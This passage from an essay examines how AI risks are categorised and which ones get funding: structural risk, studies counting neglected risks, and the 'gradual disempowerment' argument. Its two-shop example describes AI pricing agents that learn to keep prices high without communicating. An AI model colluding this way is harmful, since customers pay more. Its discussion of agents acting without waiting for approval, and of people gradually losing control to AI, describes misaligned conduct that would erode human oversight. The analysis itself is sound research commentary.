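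The Uber case shows why "structural risk" makes an awkward funding category. Like many accidents, the crash had a structural cause, so a call for proposals on structural risk could attract almost anything. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structural risk a perspective to use alongside accident and misuse. They also say that before countries could agree on rules, they would need a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, a way to monitor those lines and the political means to punish anyone who crosses them. Structural harms usually lack the first three, which are much the same as carving and operationalisation.

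Interacting AI systems can cause structural harm on a small scale. Suppose two shops use AI agents to set the price of a product that costs them $6. They share 100 customers a day, who buy from whichever shop is cheaper and split evenly when prices are equal. If both charge $10, each earns 50 × $4 = $200 a day. If one agent cuts its price to $8, its shop gets all 100 customers but still earns 100 × $2 = $200 that day. Once the other agent matches the cut, each shop earns $100. Both agents will therefore tend to learn to keep prices at $10. Neither has disobeyed its owner or sent the other a message, but the customers together pay $200 a day more than they would at $8.

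Gradient Institute's *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks* summarises the general problem: "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Its guidance is for organisations that control every agent involved. This is practical, because those organisations can act on it, but it leaves out the two shops, where no one controls both agents. Official bodies have begun to address the subject. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute, includes "Multi-Agent Stability" among its principles for managing the risks of AI agents.

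### What "alignment" leaves out

David Krueger thinks "alignment" is a dangerous word, and argues in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that it lets people skip several questions. One is assurance, or how to tell whether a system is aligned. Developers train a model by rewarding good answers, so they have to judge from the outside what it has learned. Krueger thinks assurance may be much harder than alignment itself. The methods might also stop working if companies put AI in charge of designing its successors, because the successors could work quite differently.

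Another question is whose intentions or values a system should follow. A perfectly obedient model could belong to a company that cares only about profit, or to officials planning a coup. Competition may settle this question before anyone debates it. An agent that guesses what its owner wants next and does it is more useful than one that waits for approval, so Krueger expects such agents to spread even if nobody can show they are trustworthy.

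The funding record only partly supports his complaint. Funders have paid for a lot of work on assurance under the names "evaluations" and "interpretability", so the word "alignment" has not kept money away from it. Questions about whose values count and about competition fit much less well into a technical programme, because an engineer cannot answer them by improving a model. Funders might have left them to economists and political scientists whatever the programme was called.

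### Three measurements of neglect

Researchers have tried to find out which AI risks get too little attention by counting how often each one appears in lists, papers and policy documents.

In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected published lists of AI risks. They found 17,288 records through database searches, citations and expert suggestions, chose 91 documents to read in full, and kept 43. They later added 31 that experts had recommended. The resulting 74 documents name 1,725 risks, 87% of which the team could sort into 24 categories. The average document covered eight of these categories. Only 7% of the documents (about five) included risks from interacting AI systems, and 3% (about two) included the welfare of AI systems.

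No category is specifically for data workers' conditions. The nearest covers inequality and job quality, but its description is about the effects of using AI. Only 13% of the risks arise before a system is in use, when most data labelling takes place.

A version of the original paper, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), has a full breakdown for 65 documents, which can be compared with experts' views. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated the same 24 categories in late 2025. They did so over three anonymous rounds, and could see each other's reasons and change their answers. A catastrophe meant something like a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide. The table shows the five risks they rated most severe if companies and governments carried on as before.

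| Risk | Documents that include it | Share of all listed risks | Experts' average chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 25% | 4% | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 57% | 5% | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 41% | 4% | 18.0% |
| Competition between developers or states | 21% | 1% | 16.6% |
| False information | 37% | 3% | 12.8% |

The number of researchers' lists that include a risk is a poor guide to its funding. Concentration of power appears in 41% of the documents, not far behind AI systems pursuing their own goals, at 48%. Dangerous capabilities appear in fewer documents than concentration of power does, yet governments have set up institutes to test for them.

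Power centralisation is much rarer in official documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to check which of the 24 categories appear in about 1,000 laws, standards and similar texts from the AGORA archive. Power centralisation was among the five least-covered categories, along with AI welfare, interacting systems, environmental harm and the loss of value of human work. Security, privacy and transparency were among the most covered. Most of the texts come from the United States, and many are proposals that never became law. The model also tends to mark a risk as covered merely because a document uses the language of governance. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the researchers chose the model after comparing five models with human reviewers on only six documents. The ranking is probably broadly right, but small differences between categories mean little.

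The repository also excludes documents about a single category of risk, because Slattery and colleagues wanted broad lists. A risk could therefore have hundreds of specialist papers and still look neglected. The researchers also warn that nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at five large AI companies and six American universities. A language model classed 1,178 of them as work on safety and reliability. The team then searched titles and abstracts for words related to areas they considered high-risk, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. By this count, 6% of the university papers and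 4% of the company papers dealt with those areas.

Those percentages are shares of all generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety, so they are easy to misread. Comparing companies with universities is more useful. The universities produced about 2.3 times as many papers as the companies overall, but more than six times as many on misinformation and almost six times as many on medicine.

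The choice of search words affects these results. The medical search used the terms "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it could miss a study of patients who ask a chatbot about their symptoms. The behavioural search included "addictive" and "persuasion" but no obvious word for companionship. Strauss and colleagues report that none of the behavioural papers covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, but a wider search might have found some. The finance search matched any abstract containing the word "financial", and only 18% of those papers were about safety.

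Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. Their counts cannot separate the effects of these two causes, or show what companies study without publishing. They also describe an obstacle unrelated to categories, which is that the companies hold the records of how people use their products. A university team with a grant and a well-defined question about chatbot addiction would still need those records. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give approved researchers limited access, with legal protection for both sides.

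The third measurement comes from Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026), who argue in *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* that AI ethics gives too much attention to whether machines might one day deserve rights and too little to the people biased software already harms. They compared the two subjects by counting publications on each, along with the grants and policy documents linked to those publications.

| | Robot rights and moral status | Reducing bias |
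|---|---|---|
| Publications | 9,694 | 8,769 |
| Separate grants | 1,384 | 3,808 |
| Policy documents | 136 | 902 |
| Grants per publication | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Policy documents per publication | 0.014 | 0.103 |

Karthikeyan and Boudourides write that research on harm to people "remains comparatively underfunded". Their arithmetic is correct, but it suggests the opposite, since work on bias has about three times as many grants per publication and seven times as many policy documents. They reconcile the claim with these figures by defining the blind spot as a mismatch between how much scholars publish on a subject and how much support it gets. Under this definition, better funding for bias research counts as evidence that ethics neglects bias, and more money would make the blind spot larger.

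The data are hard to check too, because the paper does not name its databases, search terms or years. A search for "moral status" could easily return work on animals or embryos, which would inflate the first column. Philosophers also need fewer grants than people who build and test software. The figures do suggest that policymakers use research on bias far more than research on robot rights, which agrees with the near absence of AI welfare from the lists that Slattery and colleagues collected. Even the survey of 272 experts had no way to record harm to an AI system. Its organisers told participants to adapt the human rights column, and several participants said their ratings reflected confusion about the question.

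### Whether "gradual disempowerment" brought resources

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Kulveit, Krueger and others, is the best recent test of what naming a problem can do. It named a worry that had almost none of the five features. People had long feared that machines might make them useless, but that fear was scattered across economics, politics and science fiction.

The argument is that institutions serve people because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do the same work more cheaply, each institution has a reason to rely on people less, and any that refuses may lose to rivals that do not. People then lose the leverage that came from being able to withhold their work. Their votes and purchases also count for less, because wealth and administration no longer depend on them. Each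 loss makes the next one harder to resist, and eventually people may be unable to regain control, even if no AI system ever rebels. The paper describes this outcome as a possible existential catastrophe.

An example with invented numbers shows why such a change is hard to notice. Suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages. If half the workforce strikes for a year, it loses 30% of its revenue. Over 20 years, AI takes over half of the paid work, and taxes on AI companies exactly replace the lost wage taxes. The same strike would then cost the government 15%, while the AI companies could cost it 30% by leaving the country. The budget balances every year and there is no incident to report, so California's law on catastrophic risk, which counts only harm from a single incident, could not apply.

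The argument depends on how far political power rests on economic usefulness. Pensioners do little paid work in most rich countries, but politicians court them because they vote. This suggests that rights can outlast usefulness, though pensioners live in societies that still depend on their children's labour. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects to another assumption, that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment might shrink the market for AI products or lead voters to restrict them. Either could stop the process early.

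The name spread quickly among researchers. *Why do we need social singularity?* cites three other papers from 2025 on gradual scenarios, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, by Krook, and by Ishizaki and Sugiyama. In July 2025 some of the people behind the original paper helped run a workshop in Vancouver on whether a world with highly advanced AI could remain good for people in the long run. That August, Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) included "gradual loss of control" among six catastrophic risks. In December, 11 months after the original paper, the MIT AI Risk Repository, a standard catalogue, added Chin's list in its *Repository Update* (2025).

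The risk of a general loss of influence became narrower in Chin's account. Chin's method describes each risk as a chain leading from a hazard through an event to a harm. For this risk, the event is "AI displaces human labour" and the harm is that people cannot afford to live. That harm is easier to measure, but it leaves out people who would keep their incomes and lose their influence. Chin also defines the risk as a series of small disruptions that weaken society until "a critical event triggers a catastrophe", though the original argument does not require such an event.

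It is much less clear whether the name has brought in money. Britain's systemic safety grants, the nearest thing to public funding for the subject, opened in October 2024, three months before the paper, so the name cannot have caused them. Open Philanthropy published its list of 21 research areas only weeks after the paper, too early to show any effect. Grants to the paper's authors would not settle the question, since funders already knew several of them. A fair test would compare the number of grants for work on the loss of human influence before and after January 2025, whatever the applicants called it.

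It is also still early, in late 2026, to reach a verdict. The National Science Foundation issued its first funding call on fairness eight years after Dwork's definition of it was released, and fairness was much easier to turn into a formula.

### Neglect or reasonable exclusion

In 2010 the sociologists Scott Frickel, David Hess and four colleagues described "undone science" as research that nobody has funded or finished, although social movements or civic groups think it worth doing. The idea is narrower than ignorance in general, because it covers only knowledge that somebody has looked for and not found.

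People living near refineries and chemical plants in Louisiana used cheap sampling kits made from plastic buckets to measure pollution when the air smelled worst. Regulators judged air quality mainly by averages over long periods, so residents often had no official standard to compare with a short peak. The missing science was about the effects of the brief, heavy exposures that the official measure was designed to average out.

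Looking for frustrated demand of this kind works well when victims know they are being harmed. A union of data workers, for example, could say which studies of pay or trauma its members need. The method works badly for a gradual loss of influence, because most of the people affected are not yet born and the rest may not notice. Funders and researchers looking for gaps can therefore both easily miss harms that have no organised group to raise them.

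Defenders of existing categories have three good replies, the simplest being that every list omits something. The average document in the repository leaves out 16 of the 24 categories, so one more omission proves nothing. A pattern across many lists is better evidence, particularly when it differs between groups. Concentration of power appears often in lists by researchers and seldom in official texts, which suggests that officials do not omit it out of ignorance. They may find it hard to write rules about it, or may not want to restrain companies that they hope will lead the world.

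Another reply is that some problems are left out because nobody knows how to make progress on them. *Gradual Disempowerment* concedes that preventing gradual disempowerment would take international coordination, comprehensive regulation and "major societal interventions". A funder with £200,000 could reasonably choose something else. But the experts in the 2026 survey thought the neglected risks could be reduced. They expected practical, cost-effective measures by companies and governments to cut the chance of a catastrophe from competition between developers or states from about 17% to 7%, one of the largest falls for any risk. For power centralisation they expected a fall from 18% to 11%.

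These figures are expert opinions, and Saeri and colleagues warn that a risk with a high starting figure has more room to fall. The experts also gave every one of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe even after such measures, which limits how well their figures separate the risks. Tractability also depends partly on earlier spending. For example, copies of abuse images became easy to detect only after Microsoft paid for a way to find them.

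The last reply is that people in another field may already be working on the harm. Economists have studied pricing software for years. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in simulations that simple learning programs can settle on high prices without communicating, much like the agents in the two shops. Competition authorities investigate dominant companies, and labour researchers study outsourced workers. A search for "AI safety" would miss most of this work. A better way to check whether a harm is neglected is to search for descriptions of the harm itself, including in fields where grant titles never contain the word "AI".

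Leaving out a harm looks more like neglect if independent experts consider it serious, someone can describe a feasible next study, and no other field is funding the work. Research on interacting AI systems seems more delayed than excluded, since experiments are feasible and official bodies have started to list the topic. Data workers may need enforceable contracts and labour inspectors more than research grants, so a science funder could reasonably leave them out. A government writing duties for AI developers would have less excuse to do so. Concentration of power is plausibly neglected in AI law, but less clearly in research, because competition economists already work on parts of it.

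Gradual loss of influence is the hardest harm to judge because experts disagree about whether it will happen. But a small team could feasibly start by publishing yearly figures on the share of national income that goes to wages, the share of tax revenue that comes from workers and the number of official decisions that no person reviews. A funder might reasonably conclude that these figures would reveal too little to be worth the money, but it can make that judgment only if its call for proposals gives somebody a reason to submit the study.
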